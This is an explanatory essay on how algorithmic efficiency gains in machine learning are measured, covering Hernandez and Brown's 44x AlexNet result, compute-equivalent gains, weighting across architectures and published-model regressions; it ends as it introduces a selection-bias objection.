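# Do Efficiency Gains Measured on a Few Neural Networks Hold for the Rest?

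## What an efficiency gain is, and what it would mean for it to generalise

Algorithmic progress in machine learning means getting the same result from less computation. Researchers usually measure it by picking a level of performance that an older system reached and counting how much computation a newer method needs to match it. The best-known figure comes from OpenAI's *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020), which found that matching AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, took 44 times less computation by 2019. Forecasters now build on such estimates, although *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) points out that they differ by an order of magnitude from one source to another. Many of the measurements cover only a few famous networks. Nobody can try every technique on every network, so some extrapolation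 from those few is unavoidable, and it matters how large the error is likely to be.

### Networks, recipes and scores

A neural network is a large pile of simple arithmetic. Each artificial neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes it through a simple nonlinear function. Neurons sit in layers, with one layer's outputs becoming the next layer's inputs, and training sets the weights. The *architecture* is the structure: which layers the network has and how they connect. Four names come up constantly:

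- AlexNet (2012) is a convolutional network, in which each neuron combines values from one small patch of the image. Its success set off the current wave of interest in neural networks.
- ResNet (2015) is a convolutional network with shortcuts that carry a layer's input past the layer and add it back in afterwards. ResNet-50 is the 50-layer version.
- The LSTM, short for long short-term memory, is a recurrent network: it processes text one piece at a time and carries a running state forward.
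- The Transformer (2017) relates all the pieces of a passage to one another directly, and most current language models use it.

The *training recipe* is everything else that defines a training run, apart from the data. It includes the *optimiser*, the rule that updates the weights (AdamW is a common one); the learning-rate schedule, which sets how large the updates are at each stage; and the initialisation, the weights' starting values. *Training compute* is the total number of floating-point operations, or FLOPs, in the run. One FLOP is roughly one addition or multiplication.

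Performance is measured in two main ways. *Validation loss* is a model's average prediction error on data that its developers held back from training, so lower is better. A *benchmark* is a fixed public test with a score. The AlexNet result uses the benchmark ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Hernandez and Brown's target was for a network's five best guesses to include the right label for 79.1% of the images.

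### The compute-equivalent gain

Scores on different tests don't share a unit. Ten percentage points on a mathematics test and ten on a general-knowledge quiz may represent very different amounts of progress. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed training compute as the common currency, and called the result the *compute-equivalent gain*. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, later wrote it as a function. Train the old method with compute C. The gain f(C) is the number that satisfies

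performance of the new method with compute C / f(C) = performance of the old method with compute C.

If the old method needs 10²⁰ FLOPs to reach some validation loss and the new one needs 2.5 × 10¹⁹, then f is 4 at that loss. Methods, as Gundlach and colleagues count them, include new architectures, new optimisers and even new ways of dividing compute between model size and quantity of data.

Davidson and colleagues work in the other direction, starting from a model that has the improvement and was trained with compute C. They estimate the compute C′ that an unimproved model would need to match it, and report C′/C. This is the same function, evaluated at the larger budget C′. Often nobody has trained the old method at that scale, so they frequently settle for a lower bound. For example, Toolformer, a small language model with access to tools such as a calculator, beat GPT-3 on several tests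 although GPT-3 had used about 20 times as much training compute, so they put the gain on those tests above 20. They acknowledge that confounders affect some of these estimates.

Converting loss into compute also magnifies small differences. Loss tends to fall towards a floor as compute, C, grows, with the loss above the floor proportional to C^(−α), where α is the *scaling exponent*. For small modern Transformers, Gundlach and colleagues measured an α of 0.093. At that value, doubling the compute removes only about 6% of the loss above the floor, so a technique that removes 6% counts as a 2× gain. A 1% error in measuring the loss above the floor looks like an 11% gain.

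*Effective compute* is actual training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain. A developer who uses 10²⁴ FLOPs with a method that has a 4× gain has 4 × 10²⁴ FLOPs of effective compute relative to the old method. Effective compute is always relative to some reference. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), a paper on the use of compute in AI regulation, gives the example of "4× effective compute relative to GPT-4 test loss". That number may change if the reference model or the performance measure changes.

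The *doubling time* is how long it takes for the gain to double, or for the compute needed to reach a fixed target to halve. If the gain grows steadily by a factor G over a period t, the doubling time is t × ln 2 / ln G. For example, a gain of 16× over four years is four doublings, so the doubling time is one year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) distinguishes two readings of such progress, less compute for the same capability or more capability for the same compute. The two are interchangeable only if the old method could reach the new capability with enough compute. If the old method's performance levels off first, the gain at the new capability is undefined (informally, infinite).

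### Five changes a gain may have to survive

A gain *transfers* if it reappears in a setting other than the one where it was first measured, even if it is smaller there. A 4× gain that shrinks to 2× keeps one of its two doublings. That is still useful, but a forecast that assumed 4× would overestimate the gain by a factor of two.

An efficiency gain may not carry over to **another architecture**, because the technique may fix a problem that only some networks have. Transformers need an explicit signal for the order of the words, and better ways of encoding that signal make them more efficient. An LSTM processes the words in sequence, so it doesn't need the signal and wouldn't benefit from a better encoding of it.

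**Other data or tasks.** The same technique applied to the same model can produce very different gains on different tasks. An extreme case in Davidson and colleagues' survey is InstructGPT, a language model whose developers trained it further on human demonstrations and preferences. The estimated gain from this extra training was more than 3,900× at following instructions and more than 130× on some other language benchmarks, but there was no gain on many benchmarks.

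**Another compute scale.** The definition allows f(C) to vary with compute. A gain is *scale-invariant* if it is the same at every amount of compute and *scale-dependent* if it grows or shrinks as compute increases. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) draws a similar distinction between compute-independent and compute-dependent advances.

A gain may not carry over to **another codebase or tuning budget**, because it is a ratio, and a badly configured old method inflates it. Gundlach and colleagues ran into this when they prepared their LSTM baseline. Their best small LSTM reached a validation loss of 6.5 with an earlier paper's recommended settings for dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. Without dropout it reached 5.9. Their scaling curve for LSTMs, extrapolated below the range they fitted it on, implies that this gap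 is equivalent to roughly a factor of eight in compute. Anyone who had left dropout on would have credited most of that factor to the Transformer.

**Other hardware.** FLOPs count operations, but people pay for time and electricity. FlashAttention, which organises the Transformer's calculations to suit the chip's memory, saves time without changing the FLOP count, so a measure based on FLOPs misses the gain. The bottleneck also varies by network. Jouppi, Young and colleagues (2017), in *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit*, modelled changes to Google's in-house AI chip, the TPU, as it ran already trained networks. Quadrupling the memory bandwidth made the LSTMs about three times faster, while quadrupling the clock rate did almost nothing for them. For the convolutional networks, the faster clock doubled the speed and the extra bandwidth made little difference.

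Passing one of these tests is little evidence that a technique will pass the others. A technique could work on every architecture in a study, and its gain could still shrink at a thousand times the compute. Most experiments vary only one or two of the five.

### "The field" needs a weighting

Suppose a technique gives a 4× gain on two architecture families that everybody benchmarks and 1.2× on eight others. How large is the gain for the field?

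The geometric mean, the usual way of averaging ratios, is the tenth root of the product of the ten gains, or about 1.5×. Suppose the two famous families use 80% of all training compute. Their compute falls from 0.80 to 0.80/4 = 0.20 of the original total, and everyone else's falls from 0.20 to 0.20/1.2 ≈ 0.17. The same work now takes 0.37 of the original compute, a gain of about 2.7×. If the two families used only 5% of compute, the gain would be about 1.24×.

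All of these answers come from the same ten measurements. In this example, the geometric mean gives the correct total only if the famous families use about 31% of compute, and there is no reason to expect anyone to have that mix. Northeastern University's *IMD4 Choosing the Right Mean*, a textbook supplement on computer performance, therefore advises measuring a real workload and weighting each program by how often it runs. *Towards a Statistical Methodology to Evaluate Program Speedups and their Optimisation Techniques* (2009) defends weighting by running time, arguing that the aim is to cut absolute time and long-running programs have more of it to cut. The choice of mean can matter in practice. When Jouppi and colleagues modelled a TPU with faster memory, the geometric mean speed-up over their six production networks was 2.6 and the weighted mean was 3.9.

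*TPU v4* (Jouppi, Kurian and colleagues, 2023) provides some real weights, in the form of the mix of networks that Google was training on its TPU v4 chips over 30 days in October 2022. The right-hand column below, calculated from those shares, gives the total saving if a technique achieved 4× on one type of network and no gain on the rest.

| Type of network | Share of TPUs in use for training | Total saving from a 4× gain on this type alone |
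|---|---|---|
| Transformers | 57% | 1.75× |
| Multi-layer perceptrons and recommendation models | 24% | 1.22× |
| Convolutional networks | 12% | 1.10× |
| Recurrent networks, including LSTMs | 2% | 1.02× |

So a large gain on ResNet-50 that stayed within convolutional networks would have saved Google about 9% of its training compute that month. These shares also change over time. In April 2019, recurrent networks took 21% of Google's TPUs and Transformers another 21%, in figures that combine training with running trained networks. *Machine Learning Fleet Efficiency* (2025), a later study of Google's machines, also describes new architectures rapidly changing what the machines run.

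Weights other than compute are also defensible. Someone who has just invented an architecture and wants to know whether the technique will help should look at the gain for the typical family, which is 1.2× in the example above. MLPerf, an industry benchmark that times the training of several networks, has no overall score because, according to *MLPerf Training Benchmark* (2019), any summary implies a weighting and "no weighting scheme is universally representative". A claim about progress in the field also depends on a weighting, even if nobody states it.

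### Why famous networks might mislead

Gains measured on a few well-known networks may overstate progress. People develop methods on the networks that everyone reports and adjust them until they work there, so part of the gain may be a fit to that network. They also publish what worked. Hernandez and Brown cite a caution from Katja Grace, who had studied decades of progress in areas such as chess and Go programs, that people notice problems where progress is fast, and that progress may well be faster on problems with good measures. They add that the tasks they studied had all received heavy investment and shown large, widely recognised progress.

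Progress in classical computer science has been uneven across problems. A survey of 113 algorithm problems, which *The Impact of Approximation on Algorithmic Progress* (2026) summarises, found dramatic improvement in 14% of them and minimal improvement in around half. Anyone who judged all 113 by the celebrated cases would have greatly overestimated the progress. Neural networks have far more in common with one another than, say, sorting has with graph search, so efficiency gains may generalise better across them than this comparison suggests.

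Scores can also make a method look better than it is for reasons unrelated to the algorithm. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, notes in a newsletter post that developers can tune models to do well on benchmarks in ways that don't carry over to real use. It also notes that better training data may account for much of what people call algorithmic progress.

Measurements may also understate efficiency gains. The first network to do something new has no older network to compare with, so the measurement leaves out the step that made the capability possible. Hernandez and Brown guess that reaching the level of the Go program AlphaGo by scaling alone, starting from the early game-playing system DQN, could have taken 1,000 times as much compute or more. Nobody would train that baseline, so the saving would go unmeasured. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, lists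 a related weakness of effective compute, which is that the concept does not separate reducing the compute needed for old capabilities from reaching new ones.

Re-running an old network can also shrink the measured gain, because modern software tends to include later improvements that are then credited to the old method. Hernandez and Brown, for example, believed that their copy of AlexNet had a better initialisation than the original. The accuracy target may matter too. Newer networks come with training recipes tuned to reach high final accuracy, not just to match AlexNet. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) argue in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* that such a low target tends to understate progress.

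There is no obvious reason for these errors to cancel, and different kinds of evidence probably contain different errors. Researchers who re-run old code can hold the data and the target constant, but they may introduce modern fixes. A collection of published results avoids those fixes because the old results were recorded at the time, but it is subject to any bias in which results were published.

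## Re-running well-known networks to a fixed score

The 44× figure comes from a simple procedure. Hernandez and Brown took AlexNet and a set of later image-recognition networks, trained them on the same ImageNet photographs, and counted the operations each one needed to match AlexNet's score. They trained fifteen networks themselves, mostly from open-source code and with few changes to the suggested settings. The designers of a sixteenth, EfficientNet-b0, supplied the figures for theirs. For each network,

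training compute = FLOPs per image × images per epoch × epochs needed to match AlexNet.

An epoch is one pass through the training set, here 1.28 million images. AlexNet took 90 epochs at 0.77 billion FLOPs per image, and EfficientNet-b0 took 4 epochs at 0.39 billion. So the number of epochs fell by a factor of 22 and the cost of an epoch by a factor of 2.0, which together make 44. (These per-image counts cover only the network's forward calculation. Training costs about three times as much, but that factor cancels in the ratio.)

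Hernandez and Brown put the doubling time at 16 months, although the two end points alone give about 15. For comparison, they reckon that Moore's law improved hardware by 11× over the same seven years. Five networks held the efficiency record after AlexNet:

| Network | Year | Gain from fewer epochs | Gain from cheaper epochs | Total gain over AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 2014 | 11× | 0.38× | 4.3× |
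| MobileNet v1 | 2017 | 8.2× | 1.35× | 11× |
| ShuffleNet v1 | 2017 | 3.8× | 5.5× | 21× |
| ShuffleNet v2 | 2018 | 4.5× | 5.5× | 25× |
| EfficientNet-b0 | 2019 | 22× | 2.0× | 44× |

The totals rise smoothly, but the sources of the savings differ between networks. An epoch of GoogLeNet took 2.6 times as much compute as an epoch of AlexNet, but GoogLeNet used less in total because it needed very few epochs. The ShuffleNets used less compute per epoch and also needed fewer epochs.

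### The record-holder and the typical network

Most of the later networks saved much less compute than the record-holders. The median of the fifteen, SqueezeNet, needed 3.6 times less compute than AlexNet. ResNet-50, probably the most famous of them, needed only 2.2 times less. VGG-11 and Wide ResNet-50 needed more than AlexNet.

Much of this spread comes from differences in network size. Researchers designed MobileNet and ShuffleNet for mobile devices, and small networks suit a target as low as 79.1%. ResNet-50 can reach about 93%, and its extra capacity mostly adds computation when the target is lower. Hernandez and Brown shrank it to a more suitable size and saved another factor of 2.1, which would bring its gain over AlexNet from 2.2× to about 4.7×. If the target is ResNet-50's own level of accuracy, the gain is infinite, because AlexNet never reaches it.

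A famous network with a low number may therefore still have contributed useful ideas. ShuffleNet and EfficientNet, for example, both use ResNet's shortcuts, called residual connections. Hernandez and Brown attribute the 44× gain to five things: residual connections, sparser connections between neurons, batch normalisation (which rescales the values inside a network during training), automated architecture search, and better choices of network size. They call these ideas relatively task-agnostic, which is a reason to expect some transfer to other tasks.

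How much each idea contributed is mostly guesswork, though. Hernandez and Brown removed components in only a few experiments and otherwise relied partly on what the original designers had said. Batch normalisation had given a 14× saving on an earlier network called Inception, but they roughly estimated that batch normalisation and residual connections together gave about 5.8× in ShuffleNet. When they tried to train a ShuffleNet without batch normalisation, it learned nothing. A component's gain clearly depends on the rest of the network, so the 14× from Inception can't simply be multiplied by the other gains.

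### How much the figure depends on the set-up

AlexNet reached 78.8% by epoch 62 and gained only 0.3 percentage points in the remaining 28 epochs. Hernandez and Brown calculate that if its designers had stopped at epoch 62, the overall gain would have been 30× instead of 44×. That decision about when to end a run in 2012 would have reduced the measured gain by about a third, with no change to the newer networks.

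The learning-rate schedule made a larger difference. The standard schedule cut the learning rate tenfold after 30 epochs, and many networks passed AlexNet's score at exactly epoch 31, so the experiment was in effect measuring when the cut happened. Hernandez and Brown switched every network they trained, except AlexNet, to a smoother schedule. This often raised the measured efficiency by 2–4×, with no meaningful change in final accuracy. If efficiency doubles every 16 months, changing this one setting had the same effect as 16 to 32 months of progress. EfficientNet-b0's designers also shortened its warm-up, the initial period when the learning rate rises gradually, from five epochs to one. The network matched AlexNet in four epochs, before the usual warm-up would have finished.

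The target is the 79.1% top-5 accuracy of an open-source version of AlexNet. The original AlexNet paper reported a higher score, 83.0%, possibly because the two tests cropped the photographs differently.

To see whether the choice of AlexNet's level mattered, Hernandez and Brown repeated the exercise for ResNet-50's level, 92.9%. EfficientNet-b1 matched it with 10× less compute after about four years, a doubling time of 17 months. They were surprised at how close this was to the 16 months for AlexNet's level. But the agreement is less certain than it looks, because OpenAI's public table of efficiency records lists 17 teraflop/s-days of compute for ResNet-50 and 0.75 for EfficientNet-b1 (a teraflop/s-day is a day of computing at a trillion operations per second). Those figures give a ratio of 23 instead of 10, which would imply a doubling time of about a year.

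Erdil and Besiroglu tested the sensitivity to the target score more systematically in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, using a statistical model of published results. They scored each network on its single best guess, a measure on which AlexNet gets about 63%. The compute needed to reach 60% halved every 7.7 months, compared with every 6.7 months for 80% and every 0.67 months for 88%, which was near the best score at the time. The choice of target therefore matters fairly little over the range that Hernandez and Brown examined, but far more close to the frontier, where early methods might need almost any amount of compute to catch up.

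### Translation, games and robots

Hernandez and Brown also calculated gains for three other tasks, using compute estimates and training records instead of re-running the systems.

| Task | Older and newer system | Gain | Period | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–French translation | Seq2Seq, Transformer | 61× | 3 years | 6 months |
| English–French translation | GNMT, Transformer | 9× | 1 year | 4 months |
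| Go | AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero | 8× | 1 year | 4 months |
| Dota 2, a video game | OpenAI Five, its rerun | 5× | 2 months | 25 days |

The 61× may overstate how fast language was improving compared with vision, because the older system in that comparison was an ensemble, meaning several separately trained networks that pool their answers. The baseline for the ensemble is 4.0 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, an earlier study of training compute, puts a single Seq2Seq network at 7.3–8.1 × 10¹⁸, about a fifth as much. The single network presumably scored lower, so it would be wrong to divide the 61 by five. But if another method could have reached the ensemble's score with less compute in 2014, the gain would be smaller.

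The game results deserve less weight, as Hernandez and Brown acknowledge. Each covers a short period and mostly reflects one research group refining its own system. The Dota baseline also includes wasted compute that has little to do with algorithms, because the game's makers changed its rules about every two weeks while the first system was training.

Dorner (2021), in *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency*, applied the fixed-score idea to systems that learn by trial and error. He used published training curves to count the steps of experience, rather than FLOPs, that an algorithm needed to reach a given score. Sample efficiency doubled every 10 to 18 months on Atari games. On simulated control tasks, it doubled every 5 to 24 months when the algorithm received the exact state of the simulation, and every 4 to 9 months when it received only images. Rates therefore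 varied several-fold within one branch of the field. Progress was exponential in every case, but these were again tasks that researchers had chosen to work on and publish about.

Hernandez and Brown suspect that other tasks with heavy investment and widely recognised progress would show similar rates of efficiency gain. They say it is unclear whether the trend holds elsewhere, and give certain reasoning tasks as an example of where the same techniques might bring only small gains.

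### The same target in dollars

Stanford DAWN's *DAWNBench* was a public contest that ended in 2020. One of its rankings compared the cost of training a network on rented cloud machines to 93% top-5 accuracy on ImageNet, which is almost exactly ResNet-50's level. Hernandez and Brown report that this cost fell from $2,323 to $12.60, or 184×, in about a year. They estimate that the FLOPs needed to reach the same accuracy fell 10× over four years.

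Unlike the FLOP count, the dollar figure also reflects faster chips, cheaper cloud rental and better use of each chip's capacity. It also depends on the starting point. The leaderboard in Stanford DAWN's *imagenet training* has two entries from the organisers in October 2017, one at $2,323 and one at $1,113. From the cheaper entry, the cost fell 88× to $12.60 in September 2018. Both early entries used ResNet-152, which needs roughly three times as many operations per image as ResNet-50, the network in the $12.60 run. ResNet-50 dates from 2015, so switching to it saved money without any new invention.

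Google's entries help separate the causes. Between March and September 2018, the cost of training ResNet-50 on its rented TPUs fell from $82.07 to $12.60. The architecture stayed the same, but the hourly price fell by about 30% and the run became 4.5 times shorter. *DAWNBench v1 Deep Learning Benchmark Results* (Petrik, 2018) attributes a 1.4× speed-up within that period to a newer version of TensorFlow. Replacing ResNet-50 with AmoebaNet, an architecture found by automated search, cut the cost by a factor of only 1.19. For CIFAR10, a smaller image dataset, Stanford DAWN's *An Analysis of DAWNBench v1, a Time-to-Accuracy Benchmark for Deep Learning* (2018) found that the top entry needed changes to the software, hardware and training recipe together.

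Dollar comparisons are still popular. In January 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, in a post that Willison (2026) quotes, reported that he could beat the 2019 language model GPT-2 on a set of 22 tests for about $73. The original training run cost about $43,000, so the cost fell 600× in seven years. By his figures, the hourly price of a chip fell by a factor of about 2.7 and the number of chip-hours by about 220. The 600× fall doesn't measure algorithmic progress alone, because even the drop in chip-hours combines better algorithms with much faster chips, and also with better training data, since the target fixes only the test score.

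### Whether 44× is too low

Hernandez and Brown think their method underestimates progress, mainly because it misses the step that first makes a capability possible. In this series that step is AlexNet, which sets the 1× baseline in 2012, so the count excludes any compute AlexNet saved over earlier systems.

They also argue that, far enough back in time, the only available method is brute-force search. This would need an astronomical amount of computation to recognise photographs or play Go well, so the savings that first made a capability possible must be far larger than those that came afterwards. For the period they studied, they suggest that new capabilities might represent an extra 100-fold saving or more.

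The limit argument is convincing about the total savings but is little help in estimating the yearly rate, because the savings since brute force are spread over many decades. The factor of 100 is also not a measurement. When the old method could never have reached the target score, Hernandez and Brown themselves recommend comparing whole curves of performance against compute, since a single ratio might be too large to mean much.

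However, as *GATE* points out, algorithms may reduce the compute needed for existing capabilities faster than they extend the frontier. For example, a developer can use distillation to train a model that needs little compute to copy one that needs much more. This can greatly reduce the compute needed to reach a known score, but it does less to reach a new one. For this reason, *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), calls the fixed-score measure "catch-up" progress. It estimates 16× or 60× a year for recent models, depending on how one averages over capability levels, and forecasts 20× for the following year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×. Distillation can't explain the 44×, because those networks were trained from scratch. But a modern fixed-score figure could easily overstate progress at the frontier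 while missing the arrival of new capabilities.

Hernandez and Brown's other reasons are more modest. They point out that their copy of AlexNet was better initialised, that the newer networks were not tuned for so low a target, and that their count leaves out savings from lower-precision arithmetic and from using chips more fully. Erdil and Besiroglu add that re-run networks benefit from modern software libraries, but this has limited relevance here because a faster library shortens the run without changing the number of operations.

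At least one omission makes the new networks look more efficient. The 44× counts only the final training run, not the architecture search that produced EfficientNet. Hernandez and Brown don't say how much compute that search used, but OpenAI's earlier study put a different search, which trained 12,800 networks, at about 4,000 times the compute of training AlexNet. Spread over enough later users, the search compute might be negligible, but it is most of the compute used by the team that does the search.

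### From one image benchmark to 7.5 million

The paper estimates that the effective compute available to the largest AI experiments rose 7.5-million-fold between 2012 and 2018. This figure multiplies two trends. OpenAI had found that the compute used in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold from AlexNet to the Go program AlphaGo Zero, and by 2018 the best network in the ImageNet series, ShuffleNet v2, had an efficiency gain of 25×. Hernandez and Brown describe this part of the paper as more speculative than the rest.

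Multiplying by 25× assumes that the gain holds for a different task and at a different scale, though nobody had measured it for either. The 25× comes from small networks that classify photographs, while the run at the top of the compute trend learned to play Go. Hernandez and Brown define effective compute as the compute that 2012 methods would have needed to reach 2018 capabilities. This requires the gain at 2018 levels of compute, but they measured it at roughly AlexNet's level, which was 300,000 times smaller. The product is right only if the gain is the same at both scales, and in later experiments the gain from moving from LSTMs to Transformers grew with compute.

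They argue that 25× is probably too low for this purpose, citing the 61× gain in translation and the new capabilities. Using 61× would raise the total to 18 million. That may be closer for language, but it still uses one pair of systems to represent a whole field.

The 300,000× figure also has a sampling problem, because it describes a trend through only 15 prominent systems, with a doubling time of 3.4 months. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) later covered 123 milestone systems and found that training compute had doubled about every six months since 2010. It attributes the difference to the earlier analysis's small sample and its assumption of a single trend, even though a separate group of very large models had appeared around 2015 and 2016. At the 2022 paper's doubling time for ordinary milestone systems, 5.7 months, compute would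 have grown about 2,000-fold in the time the older trend took to grow 300,000-fold. Hernandez and Brown avoid a contradiction by restricting their claim to runs near the 2018 peak, where the larger factor applies by definition, so their 7.5 million figure describes a few record-setting projects rather than AI research in general.

### Modernising a network from 1989

In 2022 Karpathy held one small network and its amount of training data fixed, rather than the score, and measured how much modern training methods improved the score. The network came from a 1989 paper by Yann LeCun and colleagues on reading handwritten digits. It had 9,760 weights and learned from 7,291 tiny images. The original data were lost, so he built a substitute from MNIST, a later collection of digits. His copy made 82 errors on 2,007 test images, against 102 in the original paper. He then added modern techniques one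 after another.

| Cumulative change | Passes through the data | Test errors |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of the 1989 network | 23 | 82 |
| Modern loss function for classification | 23 | 87 |
| AdamW optimiser | 23 | 72 |
| Randomly shifted copies of the images | 60 | 43 |
| Dropout and a simpler nonlinear function | 80 | 32 |

Errors fell by about 60%. Erdil and Besiroglu describe this as an improvement without additional compute, but the last version was trained with 80 passes through the data instead of 23, and Karpathy says that training took almost four times as long. He did find that extra passes alone did not substantially improve the original set-up. The difference between 82 and 87 errors could easily be chance on a test of this size, but a fall to 32 is unlikely to be. He seems to have used the same test images to judge each change, which may make the final result look slightly better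 than it is.

The result can't be converted into a compute-equivalent gain without knowing how much compute the 1989 methods would have needed to get down to 32 errors, if they could do so at all. More data did help the 1989 methods, which made 54 errors when trained for 100 passes on about seven times as many images. The modern methods made 24 errors when trained on the larger dataset.

The experiment is useful here for its list of things that didn't help. Karpathy built a miniature vision Transformer with about as many weights and operations as the old convolutional network, but it couldn't match that network's performance. He also remarks that residual connections and batch normalisation become relevant only in much larger networks, where they help keep training stable. Those are two of the five ideas that Hernandez and Brown credit for the 44× efficiency gain. A researcher who tested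 them only on the 1989 network would probably have concluded that they were useless.

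## Estimates from hundreds of published models

Hernandez and Brown could only include networks that they had time to train, and they had to choose a score at which to compare them. Fitting an equation to published results avoids both limits, because other people have already trained the models and the equation can use models with any score. Erdil and Besiroglu did this for 124 image classifiers in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) did the same for 231 language models in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, and found that the compute needed to reach a given performance halved about every 8 months between 2012 and 2023. The 90% confidence interval is 2 to 22 months, which corresponds to a gain of between 1.5× and 64× a year.

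### Reading a yearly gain off an equation

Ho and colleagues start from a scaling law that Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022, usually known as the Chinchilla law after a model they trained:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss, N is the number of weights in the model, D is the amount of training text and E is the floor that no model can beat. The second term is the loss due to the model being too small, and the third is the loss due to the data being too few. To allow for progress, Ho and colleagues multiply each of these two terms by a factor that shrinks with time, t, in years:

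L = E + (A/N^α) · e^(−at) + (B/D^β) · e^(−bt)

The last term is equal to B/(D · e^(bt/β))^β, so a year of progress reduces the loss as much as multiplying the training data by e^(b/β) would. In the same way, a year multiplies the effective number of weights by e^(a/α). Training compute is about 6ND FLOPs, so the gain in compute is the product of the two:

gain per year = e^(a/α + b/β)

Ho and colleagues' preferred fit has b = 0.038 and β = 0.030, with a very close to zero. That gives e^1.27, or about 3.5× a year, a doubling time of 6.6 months. When they refit the equation to many resampled versions of the data, the median doubling time is 6.1 months. The fit does not reliably divide progress between the two terms. When the estimate of a is high, the estimate of b is low, and only their combined effect is reasonably stable.

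The equation contains no information about algorithms, so a and b capture any improvement that size and data don't explain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this to the Solow residual in economics, the growth in output that growth in capital and labour doesn't explain. Such a residual includes new architectures and optimisers, but also cleaner training data and any change in how people run the tests.

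Erdil and Besiroglu's equation for vision is similar, but it predicts accuracy instead of loss and uses training compute instead of the number of weights. In their fit, one year adds 0.159 to a network's effective compute budget, and one unit of (natural) log compute adds 0.154. A year therefore has the same effect as multiplying compute by e^(0.159/0.154), or about 2.8, which implies a doubling time of about 8 months. Averaging over resampled data gives a slightly longer doubling time of 9 months, with a 95% interval from 4 to 25 months. This is shorter than Hernandez and Brown's estimate of 16 months, which is well within the interval.

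### Which models are in the samples

The vision sample differs from Hernandez and Brown's in the kinds of networks it includes, as well as in size. Erdil and Besiroglu left out re-implementations of old networks, which were most of what Hernandez and Brown measured. They also left out networks found by automated architecture search, presumably including EfficientNet, the source of the 44× figure. They discuss by name convolutional networks, such as AlexNet and ResNet-50, and later vision Transformers. Most of the sample comes from the later years.

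The fitted equation also divides the improvement between pairs of well-known networks into shares for algorithms, compute and data. It attributes 71% of the improvement from AlexNet to ResNeXt-101, a relative of ResNet, to algorithms. For the next step, from ResNeXt-101 to BiT-L, a much larger network trained on far more images, the share is only 25%. Both shares come from the same equation and the same 124 models, so anyone who had only one of these pairs could have concluded that algorithms explain either a quarter of progress or nearly three quarters of it.

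For language, Ho and colleagues collected about 410 models from 226 papers, of which 231 had all the information they needed. They count 103 Transformers and 127 other models, mostly recurrent networks such as LSTMs. The scores come from three standard text datasets, WikiText-103, WikiText-2 and Penn Treebank, but the first two share a test set. To keep a few papers from dominating, the main analysis includes at most three models per paper. It also excludes distilled and pruned models, models that look things up in a database, and models found by architecture search.

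This sample has a much more even mix of architectures than the few models most discussions rely on. But every model counts equally in the fit, so a small LSTM from a university group has as much influence as GPT-3. The result is closer to an average over research papers than to an average over the compute developers use, most of which goes into Transformers.

### How robust the doubling time is

Ho and colleagues tried around 90 versions of their equation. They judged each version by leaving out one model at a time and predicting its loss from the rest. They also changed the data and the assumptions in several ways:

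| Analysis | Doubling time (months) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred equation | 6.1 | 3.3 to 11.3 |
| Results pooled across different equations | 7.5 | 1.7 to 22.5 |
| With a floor on the loss | 5.4 | 2.4 to 10.8 |
| With a term for vocabulary size | 5.5 | 2.6 to 11.8 |
| Allowing for similarity between models from one paper | 4.5 | 1.5 to 9.9 |
| Only models trained on the benchmark's training text and not on its test text | 5.7 | 1.7 to 12.6 |

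The medians are fairly close together, but the result is sensitive to what counts as training data. The main analysis uses the size of the dataset, regardless of how many times a model passes over it. Counting repeated passes as extra data shortens the doubling time to 3.0 months. If Ho and colleagues also assume a single pass wherever a paper doesn't report the number of passes, the interval includes negative values, so the fit finds no significant progress. They reasonably distrust this version, because repeated text is less useful than new text and some of the models made hundreds of passes.

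The test procedure could also matter more than the table suggests. In Ho and colleagues' fit, a year of progress lowers perplexity, the exponential of the loss, by about 10%. They cite an LSTM whose perplexity fell by 30% when its developers switched from whole words to word fragments and changed nothing else. A one-off switch like that could look like three years of algorithmic progress. Ho and colleagues think that most such differences just add noise, and the check on vocabulary size partly supports this.

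### The 22,000× figure

Ho and colleagues' best-known estimate is that algorithmic efficiency rose 22,000× between 2014 and 2023. They reach this number by calculating that if the compute needed for a given loss halves every 7.5 months, it halves about 14.4 times in nine years. They start from 2014 because the earliest model whose training compute they know dates from that year. Over the same period, the compute used in large training runs grew about a million-fold, so by this estimate, more of the growth in effective compute came from using more compute than from better algorithms.

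Nobody has observed a gain of 22,000×. Ho and colleagues say that no comparison in their data shows even 10,000×, and they call the extrapolation naive. Uncertainty in the doubling time also compounds. Over nine years, a doubling time of 22 months gives only about 30×, while one of 2 months gives 2 × 10¹⁶. When Ho and colleagues looked for later models that matched an earlier model's loss with less compute, they found doubling times of 11.7 months for one reference model and 16.6 months for another. At those rates, nine years would bring gains of about 600× and 90×, although both comparisons use only a few recent models. Gundlach and colleagues have since tried to account for the 22,000× experimentally.

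Using the same data, Ho and colleagues added a term for whether a model is a Transformer and estimated the architecture's own gain at 9.6×, with a 90% interval from 4.3× to 34.5×. Hernandez and Brown's translation example gave 61×, but the two figures are not strictly comparable because the 61× covers a different task and includes three years of other improvements. Still, taking 61× as the gain from the Transformer would probably overstate it several times over.

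### Whitfill's objection

All of the robustness checks assume that the quality of algorithms depends only on the date, and therefore that all developers in a given year have equally good algorithms. Whitfill (2025) argues in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* that this assumption can badly bias the result.

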